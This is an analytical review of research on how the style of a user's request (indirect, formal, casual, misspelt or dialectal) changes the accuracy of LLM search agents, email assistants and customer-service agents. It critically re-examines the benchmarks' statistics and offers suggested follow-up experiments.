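*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) found similar repetition in a much larger dataset of 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a research search service in the second half of 2025. In a labelled sample, 37% of new queries moved to another aspect of the topic, 32% nearly duplicated the previous query, 22% narrowed it and 9% broadened it. In fact-finding sessions, near-duplicates rose to 43% by the ninth step. The logs don't record whether the agents succeeded, so some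 repeats may have been useful checks.

Ning and colleagues also found that 54% of the new words in agents' queries had appeared in documents the search had already returned. This doesn't prove that the agents took the words from those documents, but it suggests that they increasingly do so after the first search. If so, the user's wording should matter most at the start.

Models also differ in how they reword their queries. In *AgentSim* (2026), GPT-4o lengthened its follow-up queries from 5.8 to 6.4 words on average, while DeepSeek-V3 shortened its own from 5.2 to 3.9. On one collection, DeepSeek-V3 retrieved 64% fewer distinct documents than GPT-4o with the same number of queries. The two models differ in other ways too, so query length may not fully explain the gap.

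### A test that changed only the wording

*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* most directly tests whether a search loop protects users from the effects of style. One of the methods it tests is Search-o1, in which the model decides when to search and writes its own queries, up to 15 for a multi-step question. The researchers ran Search-o1 with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, and compared it with a single-pass pipeline that used the same model and the lexical retriever BM25. GPT-5-mini reworded the questions, and a program inserted the spelling errors.

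The averages below cover five of the six question collections. They exclude Natural Questions because Search-o1's scores on the original wording varied too much between runs (a standard deviation of 8.6 points). All scores are for answer match.

| Wording | Single-pass pipeline | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.7% | 54.4% |
| Informal | 26.1% (−5.6 points) | 49.1% (−5.3) |
| Less readable | 27.5% (−4.2) | 51.0% (−3.4) |
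| Grammar errors | 27.9% (−3.8) | 50.4% (−4.0) |
| Rephrased as a statement | 28.7% (−3.0) | 52.0% (−2.4) |
| Rephrased as a command | 28.5% (−3.2) | 51.9% (−2.5) |
| Spelling errors | 23.3% (−8.4) | 45.2% (−9.2) |

Search-o1 answered far more questions correctly than the pipeline in every wording, but changes in wording lowered its accuracy by about as many percentage points. Its relative losses were smaller. Informal wording reduced its correct answers by 10%, compared with 18% for the pipeline.

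The agent also did not search more to make up for bad spelling. When the researchers replaced BM25 with the dense retriever Contriever, Search-o1 averaged 4.9 searches per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of multi-step questions. When the questions were misspelt, that average fell to 4.4 and accuracy fell from 59% to 46%.

However, the spelling errors were severe. One published example begins "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme". Lighter typos do much less damage. *RAFT* (2026), a study of troubleshooting systems, swapped neighbouring letters in 2% of longer words, and the results changed by at most 0.33 percentage points. *PQR* (2026), which searches for realistic questions that make shopping assistants fail, notes that character-level changes alone are often not enough to do this.

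Rewrites by people also lowered accuracy. Twelve researchers reworded 100 questions from each collection, and Search-o1's accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA with GPT-4o mini fell from 27% to about 15%. These rewrites are weaker evidence about the effect of style, because the instructions allowed people to leave out information as long as the same answer still fitted. The rewrites were also much shorter than the originals.

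The researchers argue that such rewrites cause drift, which makes searches miss the evidence and leads to wrong answers. Their example is a question about which of two directors is older, the one who made *Harvest: 3,000 Years* or the one who made *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert*. The agent's first two queries were almost the same for both wordings and found relevant pages. After that, the agent given the reworded question searched for a "korean movie director", though *Harvest* is Ethiopian.

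The example is weak evidence about the effect of rewording. The run with the original wording also strayed, looking up the birth year of Giuliano Carnimeo, an Italian director who made neither film. Both runs chose words partly at random, so two runs with identical wording might have diverged at the same point. Across all the human rewrites, drift had a moderate rank correlation with missed evidence (0.35 in absolute value, where 1 is perfect), and missed evidence had a weak one with lost accuracy (0.20). Drift probably does some harm, but these figures leave most of the lost accuracy unexplained.

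### Single-word changes inside the loop

In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) altered the agents' queries instead of the users' questions. They changed a single word in each query, by substituting a synonym, adding a keyword or deleting one, and ran the original and altered queries through the same search engine. For many pairs, the cosine similarity between the two sets of results was below 0.6, where the maximum is 1.

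Of the three edits, replacing words with synonyms comes closest to changing only the style of a query. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that synonyms were consistently difficult for the newer retrievers it tested. Deleting or adding a keyword can change what the query asks for, in which case the results should change. A low score also doesn't mean the answer is wrong, since two different sets of documents may both contain the right answer.

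To measure the effect on answers, Fu and colleagues altered only the first query of each run. They had GPT-4o-mini remove a word, insert a random one, or replace a word with one of similar meaning, then counted how many correct answers became wrong. They compared Search-R1, an agent trained mainly on whether its final answers were right, with their own agent, RE-Searcher, which they had trained to recover from bad searches.

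RE-Searcher must write down a goal before each search, such as finding a director's birth year. After reading the results, it must state whether they meet the goal. If they don't, it rewrites the query and keeps the goal. Fu and colleagues first trained it on about 1,000 example runs generated with GPT-4o. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and the required format. The agent also received a small bonus whenever GPT-4o-mini agreed with its judgment of the search results. Without the bonus, those judgments were little better than chance.

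The share of correct answers that the disturbance turned into wrong ones was 8.57 percentage points lower for RE-Searcher than for a Search-R1 agent of the same size. Even the 3-billion-parameter RE-Searcher was more robust than the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1, and the larger RE-Searcher did about as well as GPT-4o.

Some of that advantage would appear without any disturbance, because RE-Searcher is also more consistent when rerun. The larger version got 8.7% of questions right in only one of two undisturbed runs, compared with about 11.8% for Search-R1. Half of those questions would go from right to wrong by chance, or 4.4% of all questions for RE-Searcher and 5.9% for Search-R1. If Fu and colleagues' figure is also a share of all questions, chance accounts for about 1.5 points of the gap, and most of the advantage remains.

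The training improved accuracy less. The bonus for correct verdicts raised exact-match scores by 6 to 7 points on two multi-step collections, but by only 0.8 points on average in a broader comparison. Fu and colleagues also never reworded the user's question, so their results concern recovery from bad queries regardless of cause.

### Finding the page and still missing the answer

A loop can make up for a bad first query only if the agent uses the evidence it finds later. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* by taking questions that models had answered wrongly from memory, putting the wrong answer into the conversation, and letting the agent search. These errors come from memory rather than a user's phrasing, but to correct either kind, the agent has to find better evidence and act on it.

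When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of documents containing the answer that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5 to 6). The researchers then placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, and the agents often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the model's input worked much better, raising accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage, though on only about 25 questions each. Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until its budget ran out and never gave an answer.

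Better recall therefore doesn't guarantee better answers when an agent searches repeatedly. If a casually worded request leads to a poor first search, the agent may never read the right page, even if a later search lists it.

### Missing detail in requests for research

Deep research agents run many searches and write a long report with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested what happens when users give these agents too little detail. They compared the first and final versions of questions that three junior researchers had put to an agent. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version added information, usually limits of scope, technical terms or preferences about the answer. They then removed such details from questions in three benchmarks or made them vaguer.

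A model graded each report against the complete question. On the ResearchQA benchmark, removing all three kinds of detail lowered the average score from 0.79 to 0.29 for DR Tulu, from 0.84 to 0.33 for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 0.61 to 0.22 for GPT-5.4 with search tools. The cited sources supported the reports' claims about as often as before, but the reports answered broader or different questions.

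One complete question was about nebulised tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question left out the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Its report reasonably answered the question it was given, so the drop doesn't count as failing the invariance test.

Technical terms are harder to classify. Replacing the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus" loses information, and the score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But when "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu's answer still discussed both substances, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. People who don't know a technical term have to use looser wording, which changes both the style of the request and how much detail it gives.

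A good assistant would ask about the missing detail. GPT-5.4 did so for 18% of the vaguest ResearchQA questions, and the other two agents for about 1% or less. In most runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. A smaller share of the words in their search queries came from the user, and a larger share came from outside the user's words, earlier queries and retrieved documents. Wen and colleagues infer that the agents filled the gaps from what they had learned in training.

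### A style test for current research agents

QwQ-32B and GPT-4o mini are several generations old, and no published experiment seems to vary only the formality or grammar of requests to the research agents of late 2026. Such an experiment would need to reword requests without changing any name, date or limit on scope. It would also need to record the agent's first query. If rewording the request doesn't change that query, the agent has probably filtered out the difference, and if it does, researchers can follow the change through the later searches.

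Comparing the reports directly would not isolate the effect of rewording, because they differ too much even when the prompt stays the same. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) ran one commercial agent ten times on an identical prompt. The typical overlap between two reports was only about 12% for the organisations, AI models and other entities they named, and about 1% for the web addresses they cited. The experiment would have to score each report against fixed requirements, as Wen and colleagues did, and run every wording several times.

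Rewording could ruin an agent's search without lowering its score if the agent can answer the questions from memory. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced agents' search results with generated documents and found that agents answered many questions in HotpotQA, a popular benchmark, from memory even when every document was factually wrong. Questions about events after the model's training would avoid this problem, because the agent would have to search for the answers.

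## Email assistants that search and act

An email assistant searches a mailbox much as a RAG pipeline searches documents, but it can also forward, send and delete messages. A change in wording can therefore affect what it does as well as what it finds. In *Lost in the Request* (October 2026), Chen and colleagues tested both effects and recorded each run in enough detail to show where it went wrong.

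### Ten rewrites and four dialects

They reworded every request along five axes. Four of the axes have a control at one end, which is a plain rewrite that should make no difference. The fifth, formality, has no neutral end, so both of its ends count as styles.

| Axis | Control | Style under test |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | Direct | Indirect: a hint, a stated need or an observation |
| Formality | None | Formal: courteous full sentences without contractions. Casual: lower case, shorthand and slang |
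| Verbosity | Concise | Verbose: the request in the middle of unrelated chatter |
| Emotion | Calm | Charged: obvious stress, frustration or urgency |
| Grammaticality | Grammatical | Ungrammatical: a learner's word order and slips |

GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the requests. Models asked for a single indirect version of each request tend to open them all the same way, so the experiment would have tested one phrase rather than a style. To avoid this, GPT-5.4-mini wrote six candidates for each styled version, using different tactics such as mentioning a gap in the email or saying that someone else had asked. A program then picked an acceptable candidate whose opening words it had used least.

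Four more conditions imitate Indian, Colloquial Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English. Chen and colleagues produced them with *Multi-VALUE* (2022), a program that applies grammatical rules from an atlas of 235 features in 75 varieties of English. By default, it always applies a variety's obligatory features but applies rare ones 30% of the time. Chen and colleagues set feature density to the maximum and describe the result as a deliberate worst case.

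A program rejected any rewrite that had lost a number or a protected detail such as an address. GPT-5.4 then checked that each remaining rewrite kept the original intent, showed the target style and, for most styles, was something a person might plausibly have typed. Dialect rewrites also had to change at least two features from the atlas. Two of the researchers independently labelled 120 rewrites, and they agreed on intent every time and on style and naturalness about 80% of the time.

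### Three benchmarks and their scores

Ryan's *EnronQA* (2025) tests only search and answering. It contains 528,304 questions about 103,638 emails from 150 mailboxes at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. Chen and colleagues used 400 of the questions. For each one, a retriever searched a single mailbox, typically of a few hundred emails, and passed the five top-ranked emails to the model, which answered in one sentence. GPT-5.4 graded the answer against a reference answer. Each question has one source email, so Recall@5 is the share of questions for which that email reached the model.

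*ToolTalk*, by Farn and Shin (2023), consists of conversations in which an agent handles emails, calendars, reminders and similar tools. Chen and colleagues used its 50 hard conversations. Let $G$ be the tool calls that a conversation requires, $M$ the required calls that the agent made, $A$ all its actions (calls that change something, such as sending a message) and $I$ the incorrect actions. Then:

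$$\text{recall} = \frac{|M|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{incorrect-action rate} = \frac{|I|}{|A|}$$

A conversation succeeds only if the agent makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. Before each turn, the test restores the correct history, so an early mistake can't cause later ones.

*WorkBench*, by Styles, Miller and colleagues (2024), tests agents on five simulated databases, including an inbox of 500 emails. An agent succeeds if the databases end up in exactly the right state, whatever steps it took. Chen and colleagues used the 90 tasks that need only email, but left all 26 of the benchmark's tools available.

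Their main model was GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) places it below the flagship Sol and describes it as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

Chen and colleagues ran each EnronQA question once per wording, so they applied the exact McNemar test to the questions whose outcome switched. On the other two benchmarks, they ran every wording three times, averaged the results for each task $i$, and took the difference $d_i$ between the rewrite and the original. They then used a paired bootstrap, in which they resampled the tasks with replacement 10,000 times and averaged the $d_i$ each time. The middle 95% of those averages forms the confidence interval, and the $p$-value is twice the share of averages that fall on the less common side of zero.

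### Indirect and formal requests do the most damage

The table shows Terra's original scores and the change in percentage points for each rewrite. The EnronQA results use SPLADE as the retriever. Bold marks $p$-values below 0.05.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | **−3.2** | **−22.4** | **−10.7** |
| Formal | −1.0 | **−13.9** | **−12.2** |
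| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | **−3.0** | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Charged | +0.5 | −8.7 | **−8.5** |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | **−9.3** | −4.1 |
| Direct (control) | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Concise (control) | 0.0 | **−9.0** | +4.1 |
| Calm (control) | −0.5 | +1.3 | −1.9 |
| Grammatical (control) | 0.0 | −4.8 | −2.6 |

Indirect wording is the only style that causes a statistically significant loss on every benchmark. The loss on EnronQA is small. The published figures imply that, of the 400 questions, indirect wording turned 17 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right. On ToolTalk, the agent lost more than two fifths of its successes, but the test used only about 50 conversations, so the 95% interval for the loss is wide, from 10.9 to 35.4 points.

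Including the dialects, Chen and colleagues ran 42 of these tests and didn't correct for the number. Chance alone would produce about two $p$-values below 0.05, and they found 16, so most of those effects are probably real, but the borderline ones are doubtful. The strict Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, requires a $p$-value below about 0.0012. The losses on ToolTalk for indirect and formal requests meet that threshold. The same two losses on WorkBench narrowly miss it, at 0.002 and 0.003, and the ungrammatical result on ToolTalk, at 0.048, is far above it.

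The concise control is another reason to distrust ToolTalk's smaller losses. Concise wording should have made no difference, but it lost 9.0 points, almost as much as ungrammatical wording. Chen and colleagues suggest that shortening an already terse instruction isn't neutral. That may be right, but then a 9-point loss on this benchmark can occur without bad grammar. Only indirect wording lost far more than the control, while formal wording lost somewhat more.

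WorkBench's 90 email tasks come from nine templates with ten tasks each, which violates the bootstrap's assumption that the tasks are independent. The interval for formal wording, 4.1 to 21.1 points, is therefore probably too narrow.

The WorkBench figure for indirect requests is even less certain. The checks accepted only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites, but the results table counts all 90. If the score includes the 26 rejected rewrites, many of which no longer identified the right record, they could account for the entire 10.7-point loss, a net 29 more failed runs out of 270. If the original wording replaced them, the true loss from indirect wording is larger.

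Memorisation is less of a worry. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) warn that models may have seen the benchmark's public tasks in training, which would give the original wording an advantage over any rewrite. That would have lowered scores on the control rewrites too, but three of them lost less than 3 points and the concise one gained 4.

### Losses in the search and losses after it

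On EnronQA, the effect of verbosity depends almost entirely on the retriever. With the lexical retriever BM25, verbose requests reduced Recall@5 by 28 points and Terra's accuracy by 26 points. With the learned-sparse retriever SPLADE, they barely changed recall and reduced accuracy by 3 points.

BM25 also matches words that have nothing to do with the question, so if the user mentions needing a coffee, emails about coffee move up the ranking. SPLADE can learn to give such words little weight. The more padding the rewrite added, the worse BM25 did. Chen and colleagues took the questions for which BM25 had found the right email with the original wording and sorted them by how much longer the verbose version was. BM25 still found 95.7% of the emails in the least padded quarter, but 44.6% in the most padded quarter, where requests were at least 3.6 times their original length.

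A developer who tested only the original questions would have missed this, because the two retrievers had nearly the same Recall@5 on them (92.8% for BM25 and 93.5% for SPLADE).

Indirect requests caused errors even when the search worked. With SPLADE, they lowered accuracy by 3.2 points but recall by only 1.8. Even if every additional email the search missed led to a wrong answer, the search would explain only about half the drop in accuracy. The dialects together lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and recall by 0.9. Chen and colleagues attribute both drops in accuracy to errors after retrieval, an explanation that fits the dialects better than indirect requests. The explanation also fits verbose requests, which still lowered accuracy by 3 points with SPLADE while recall barely changed.

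They examined 118 wrong answers that Terra gave even though it had the right email. In 44 of these cases, the original wording had produced a correct answer. They conclude that the rewrites made the model misread the request, for example by answering with a name when the question was about a time. But only six of the 44 errors were of types seen solely after rewording: four answers of the wrong type and two false claims that the email didn't contain the answer. The most common error, unsupported content, was about as frequent among the other 74 wrong answers. Nine of the 44 weren't really the model's fault, because the reference answer was faulty or the grader was too strict.

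The rewrites caused more errors on complicated questions. The six styles turned about 4% of correct answers into wrong ones when questions needed several steps of reasoning or asked for several things, compared with 1.6% for simple questions.

When the right email didn't reach the model, Terra rarely warned the user. In 74% of the 237 such cases it answered confidently, and in 23% it reported that the information wasn't there.

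### Required actions left undone

In these experiments, rewording a request mostly led the agent to skip required calls rather than take incorrect actions. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that Terra made fell by 11.3 points for indirect requests and 10.3 for formal ones. The rate of incorrect actions rose by 3.0 points for indirect requests and fell by 1.9 for formal ones, but neither change was significant.

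The drop in performance on formal requests doesn't seem to be an artifact of how ToolTalk grades messages. ToolTalk accepts a message's text only if its similarity score against the reference exceeds 0.9, and a formal request might lead the agent to write a more formal message, which could then be rejected. But a rejected message would count as both a missing action and an incorrect one, and formal wording didn't increase incorrect actions.

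On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of runs in which the agent made no tool call from 0.4% to 12.2%, or from 1 run in 270 to 33. This increase of 32 runs is nearly as large as the drop in accuracy, which was 33 runs. Unwanted changes to the databases fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, as one would expect from an agent that more often does nothing. The agent would therefore have scored better on a safety test that counted only harmful actions.

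On WorkBench, indirect requests raised the share of runs without a tool call only to 1.5%. Chen and colleagues argue that the agent made the wrong calls instead, citing an 8.4-point drop in an F1 score that compares its calls with the reference calls. But casual wording lowered the same score by 14.8 points and accuracy by only 0.4 points. An agent can evidently make quite different calls and still leave the databases in the right state, so the drop in F1 does little to explain why the indirect requests failed.

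Some of these omissions may be harmless. If Terra responded to a formal request by asking whether to go ahead, the test recorded a failure because no user was there to say yes. In practice, the user would have lost a few seconds. Chen and colleagues don't report what the agent wrote in the 33 runs or how the runs were spread across templates. One template could account for most of them, since ten tasks failing three times each would produce 30 failures.

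### Why formal wording did the harm

The email and question-answering results conflict less than they seem to. In question answering, informal wording lowered performance relative to a formal baseline. In the email tests, casual wording made no significant difference to Terra on any benchmark, while formal wording lowered both agents' performance.

The informal rewrites in the earlier study added chatter, whereas Chen and colleagues told their rewriting model to remove phrases such as "according to the email". Both retrievers in the earlier study were dense, and when Chen and colleagues used a dense retriever, BGE-M3, casual wording did lower Terra's score on EnronQA by a significant 3.2 points. Finding one email among a few hundred is also easier than searching a large collection, so wording can do less damage.

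Formal wording had no significant effect on EnronQA, so Terra has no general trouble understanding it. Formal rewrites may instead do harm when they turn a command into a polite question. The agent then has to interpret "Would you be able to forward this?" as a request, not an enquiry about its abilities. Any current model can surely follow this convention, but it may not do so every time.

A more mundane explanation is that the rewriting model may have turned commands into questions. Its instructions describe every request as "a QUESTION about an email", and for the formal style they suggest openings such as "Could you please confirm..." and "I wanted to check...". The paper lists only one set of instructions per style, so the same set was probably used for tasks that call for an action. It could turn "Delete Dana's last email" into "Could you please confirm that Dana's last email should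 be deleted?", and an agent that replies to this without deleting anything has arguably done the right thing.

The intent check might miss such a change, because its instructions are also written for questions and cover only whether both versions request the same information. All 90 formal rewrites on WorkBench passed it. Reading those rewrites would show whether any of them contain such a change. Until then, the 12.2-point loss is weak evidence that formality itself is the problem.

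### The buried verb

Chen and colleagues propose that the agent does less because the grammar of the reworded request makes the action less prominent. The verb "forward" names the action, and it is the main verb in "Forward Dana's email". In "I would be grateful if you could forward Dana's email", the main clause is about gratitude and "forward" is in a subordinate clause. The verb does not appear in "It would help if the accounts team had Dana's email".

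To check this, they used a parser, a program that labels the grammatical structure of sentences, to count how often the original main verb remained the main verb after rewriting.

| Style | ToolTalk: verb kept | ToolTalk: change in success | WorkBench: verb kept | WorkBench: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 5% | −22.4 | 5% | −10.7 |
| Formal | 27% | −13.9 | 16% | −12.2 |
| Verbose | 36% | −4.7 | 14% | −1.9 |
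| Ungrammatical | 48% | −9.3 | 26% | −4.1 |
| Casual | 55% | −4.0 | 19% | −0.4 |
| Charged | 56% | −8.7 | 22% | −8.5 |

ToolTalk fits the account fairly well. Across all ten rewrites, including the controls, the correlation between how often a rewrite keeps the main verb and how well the agent maintains its score is about 0.84, though it falls to about 0.65 without the indirect rewrites. On WorkBench the correlation is about 0.60, and 0.43 without the indirect rewrites. The verbose requests on WorkBench are a clear counterexample, since they kept the main verb about as rarely as the formal ones but lost only 1.9 points. An agent that can find the requested action in the middle of a long paragraph should also be able to find it in a subordinate clause.

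In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), Gong, Han and colleagues studied seven open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-8B. Changing a single verb in a coding request, such as "write" to "discuss", made the model reply in text instead of calling a tool. They kept only pairs of requests where this happened, so their work explains the switch but doesn't show how common it is. Switching is also the right response, because someone who asks to discuss code doesn't want a file written.

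The surrounding instructions, which list the tools and the format for calling them, already make the model likely to call a tool. The average probability of a tool call was 0.85 with neutral verbs such as "handle" and 0.004 with analysis verbs such as "discuss". Gong and colleagues traced most of the difference to internal features that suppress the call when the request uses an analysis verb, and found less evidence that action verbs add a signal of their own. Qwen3-8B also called a tool for at least 160 of 600 requests that contained no action verb, such as statements that began "I haven't gotten to".

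If Terra works in a similar way, a verb that seems to ask for a reply would stop it from calling a tool, but a missing or buried action verb would not. "Confirm" and "check" are closer to "discuss" than to "forward", which would explain why formal requests produced so many runs without a tool call when verbose ones didn't. This is a guess, because Gong and colleagues tested much smaller models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in Qwen3-8B, and looked only at the first token of the response.

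A direct test would vary the verb and the formality separately:

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Action is the main verb | Please forward Dana's email to the accounts team. | fwd dana's email to accounts |
| Action is in a subordinate clause | I would be grateful if you could forward Dana's email to the accounts team. | was wondering if u could fwd dana's email to accounts |
| Main verb invites a reply | Please confirm that you will forward Dana's email to the accounts team. | lmk that ur gonna fwd dana's email to accounts |

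If Chen and colleagues are right, success should be lower in the second row than in the first, in both columns. If the suppression account is right, success should be much lower only in the third row. A difference between the columns would mean that formality matters in itself. It would be easier to start by comparing success on the formal rewrites they already have, between those that kept the main verb and those that didn't.

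### How often people ask indirectly

In *Making Task-Oriented Dialogue Datasets More Natural by Synthetically Generating Indirect User Requests*, Mannekote, Nam and colleagues (2024) give the example of saying "It's cold in here" to get someone to turn up the heating. They wrote that large language models handle such requests effectively, but that the smaller models on virtual assistants have trouble with them. Terra's results on ToolTalk suggest that the claim about large models was too optimistic, at least for requests that require several tool calls.

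Indirect requests are also common. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and found that the indirect share of requests rose from 34.3% in 2023 to 41.7% in 2025. Their category is broader than the email study's because it includes sentence fragments and text pasted without any instruction. The closest match, statements such as "I need this song translated", made up about a fifth of requests in 2025. Courtesy is rarer and declining. In 2025, 10.9% of requests contained a politeness marker or similar social phrase, down from 16.2%. People may well write more formally to an assistant at work than to a chatbot, but these figures suggest that indirect wording affects more users than formal wording does.

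### The strongest model is not the steadiest

Chen and colleagues repeated the EnronQA and ToolTalk experiments with GPT-5.4-mini and with Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model. On ToolTalk, success changed by these amounts, again with bold for $p$-values below 0.05:

| Wording | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.4-mini | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Indirect | **−22.4** | **−19.7** | **−14.3** |
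| Formal | **−13.9** | **−16.7** | −3.5 |
| Casual | −4.0 | −6.0 | −3.3 |
| Verbose | −4.7 | +2.7 | −5.3 |
| Charged | −8.7 | +3.3 | −4.7 |
| Ungrammatical | **−9.3** | **−17.3** | −9.3 |

Terra had the highest original score on both benchmarks but also the largest number of statistically significant losses. Across styles and dialects, 11 of its 20 comparisons were significant, against 8 for GPT-5.4-mini and 1 for Kimi-K2.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing a stronger model is no substitute for measuring robustness.

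The count exaggerates the difference, because a model that succeeds more often has more successes to lose. Averaged over the six styles, Terra lost 10.5 points on ToolTalk, GPT-5.4-mini 9.0 and Kimi-K2.6 6.7. Relative to their original scores, these are losses of 20%, 24% and 17%. By this measure, Kimi-K2.6 is still the steadiest, but not by much, and Terra is steadier than GPT-5.4-mini. Kimi-K2.6 also made significantly fewer of the required calls when requests were formal, although its success rate hardly changed. Presumably many of the calls it missed were in conversations it would have failed anyway.

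Farn and Shin reported that GPT-4 succeeded in 50.0% of the same hard conversations in 2023, almost as many as Terra. Three years of progress should have made a bigger difference, so some of Terra's failures probably come from ToolTalk's strict reference answers.

### Dialects at full strength

The four dialect conditions changed Terra's scores as follows:

| Variety | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
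|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | **−3.9** | **−14.7** | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | **−2.6** | **−8.7** | **−7.0** |
| Black South African English | **−2.7** | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | **−2.7** | −6.8 | −0.4 |

The EnronQA losses are consistent across varieties, but the other two benchmarks show no stable ranking. On ToolTalk, Black South African English did not lower Terra's score but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's by 18 points. Kimi-K2.6 had no significant dialect loss on either benchmark.

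In Chen and colleagues' tests, dialect wording lowered EnronQA accuracy by 3.0 points on average, compared with 1.8 for ungrammatical wording. They suggest that something beyond isolated grammatical errors explains the larger drop. But the gap is about five questions in 400, and they didn't test whether it could be due to chance. The dialect rewrites also used dialect features at maximum density, while the instructions for ungrammatical rewrites warned against including every possible error. A fair comparison would need similar amounts of change in both.

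People who speak these varieties don't use every feature whenever they could, and many write to software in near-standard English, so the results can't show how much worse the service is for actual speakers. Chen and colleagues say their claims are about the systems, not the speakers. Testing requests written by speakers of each variety, or running the same program at several lower feature densities, would give a more realistic estimate.

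### Possible remedies

Chen and colleagues tested no remedies, but their results suggest where to try them. Replacing BM25 with SPLADE removes most of the harm from verbosity. For indirect and formal requests, the assistant could first restate the request as a plain command, then act on that. The direct control is somewhat encouraging, because Terra never lost as much as 3 points on a benchmark when requests were reworded as explicit commands or questions. But those rewrites started from clear originals, and a model that misreads a hint may write down the wrong command. An operator can also count how often an assistant finishes without calling any tool, even without knowing the right outcome. On WorkBench, that count would have flagged the 33 runs with formal requests in which the agent did nothing.

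## General assistants and customer-service agents

General assistants answer questions that may require web browsing, files and code. Customer-service agents have to find out what a customer wants through conversation before changing a booking or an order. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on reworded tasks of both kinds. The oldest models came out in early 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in April and May 2026.

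To test general assistance, Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions with short factual answers that take from one step to more than six. For customer service, they used the airline part of τ-bench ("tau-bench"), where a second language model plays the customer and the agent succeeds only if it leaves the airline's database in exactly the right state. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the remaining 26.

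GPT-4o wrote five variants of each task that imitate hurried typing, with lower case, typos, abbreviations, sentence fragments and asides. The agents also attempted every original task five times. The score for robustness to rewording is:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on the variants}}{\text{accuracy on the originals}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.90. An agent that rises from 60% to 63% scores 1, because of the cap.

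When requests were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several models lost a lot on GAIA. The newest models did better than older ones, though Rabanser and colleagues call the improvement modest. Models differed more in their robustness to rewording than in the other two kinds of robustness in the study, which were robustness to tool faults (such as timeouts and server errors) and to format changes (such as renamed data fields). Most models scored near 1 on both of those. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures well but do worse when a request is rephrased.

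### How the cap turns noise into fragility

If rewording has no effect at all, the ratio will still land a little above or below 1 by chance. The cap removes the lucky results and keeps the unlucky ones, so the average score of an unaffected agent is below 1. A calculation that isn't in the paper shows by how much. Suppose the uncapped ratio $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then:

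$$E[\min(X, 1)] = 1 - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1 - 0.4\,\sigma$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the agent scores exactly 1 half of the time and averages about 0.92 the other half, so its expected score is about 0.96. Rewording did not reduce the agent's successes, but a reader who sees 0.96 would conclude that it reduced them by 4%.

A standard deviation of 0.1 is plausible for τ-bench. With 26 tasks, five attempts at each and an accuracy of 60%, chance would produce roughly this figure if every attempt were an independent draw. The true figure should be smaller, since agents nearly always succeed at some tasks and nearly always fail at others.

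The bias is also larger for weaker models, because the same number of lucky or unlucky runs is a bigger share of a small total. Under the same assumptions, a model unaffected by rewording would score about 0.975 if its accuracy were 80% and about 0.92 if its accuracy were 30%. Newer models are more accurate, so they would appear more robust than older ones even if rewording affected none of them. This bias could explain some of the modest improvement on τ-bench.

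The cap can't explain the whole result, though. The scores for tool faults and format changes have the same cap and cluster near 1 on τ-bench, which suggests that the noise there is well below the worst case. GAIA has over six times as many tasks, so an unaffected model with 60% accuracy would still score about 0.98, and the pronounced drops on GAIA are probably real. Leaving the ratio uncapped would easily settle the matter, as would using the same formula to compare two batches of runs that both have the original wording.

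### A gentle test of broken tools

The comparison with tool faults is weaker than it looks. The program that injects the faults picks 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retries each of these calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, only about 2% of tool calls returned an error to the agent, and an agent that made ten calls had about an 80% chance of seeing no errors. But the rewording affected every task. So the study shows that agents tolerate rare faults better than constant rewording, which is less surprising than the finding the paper reports.

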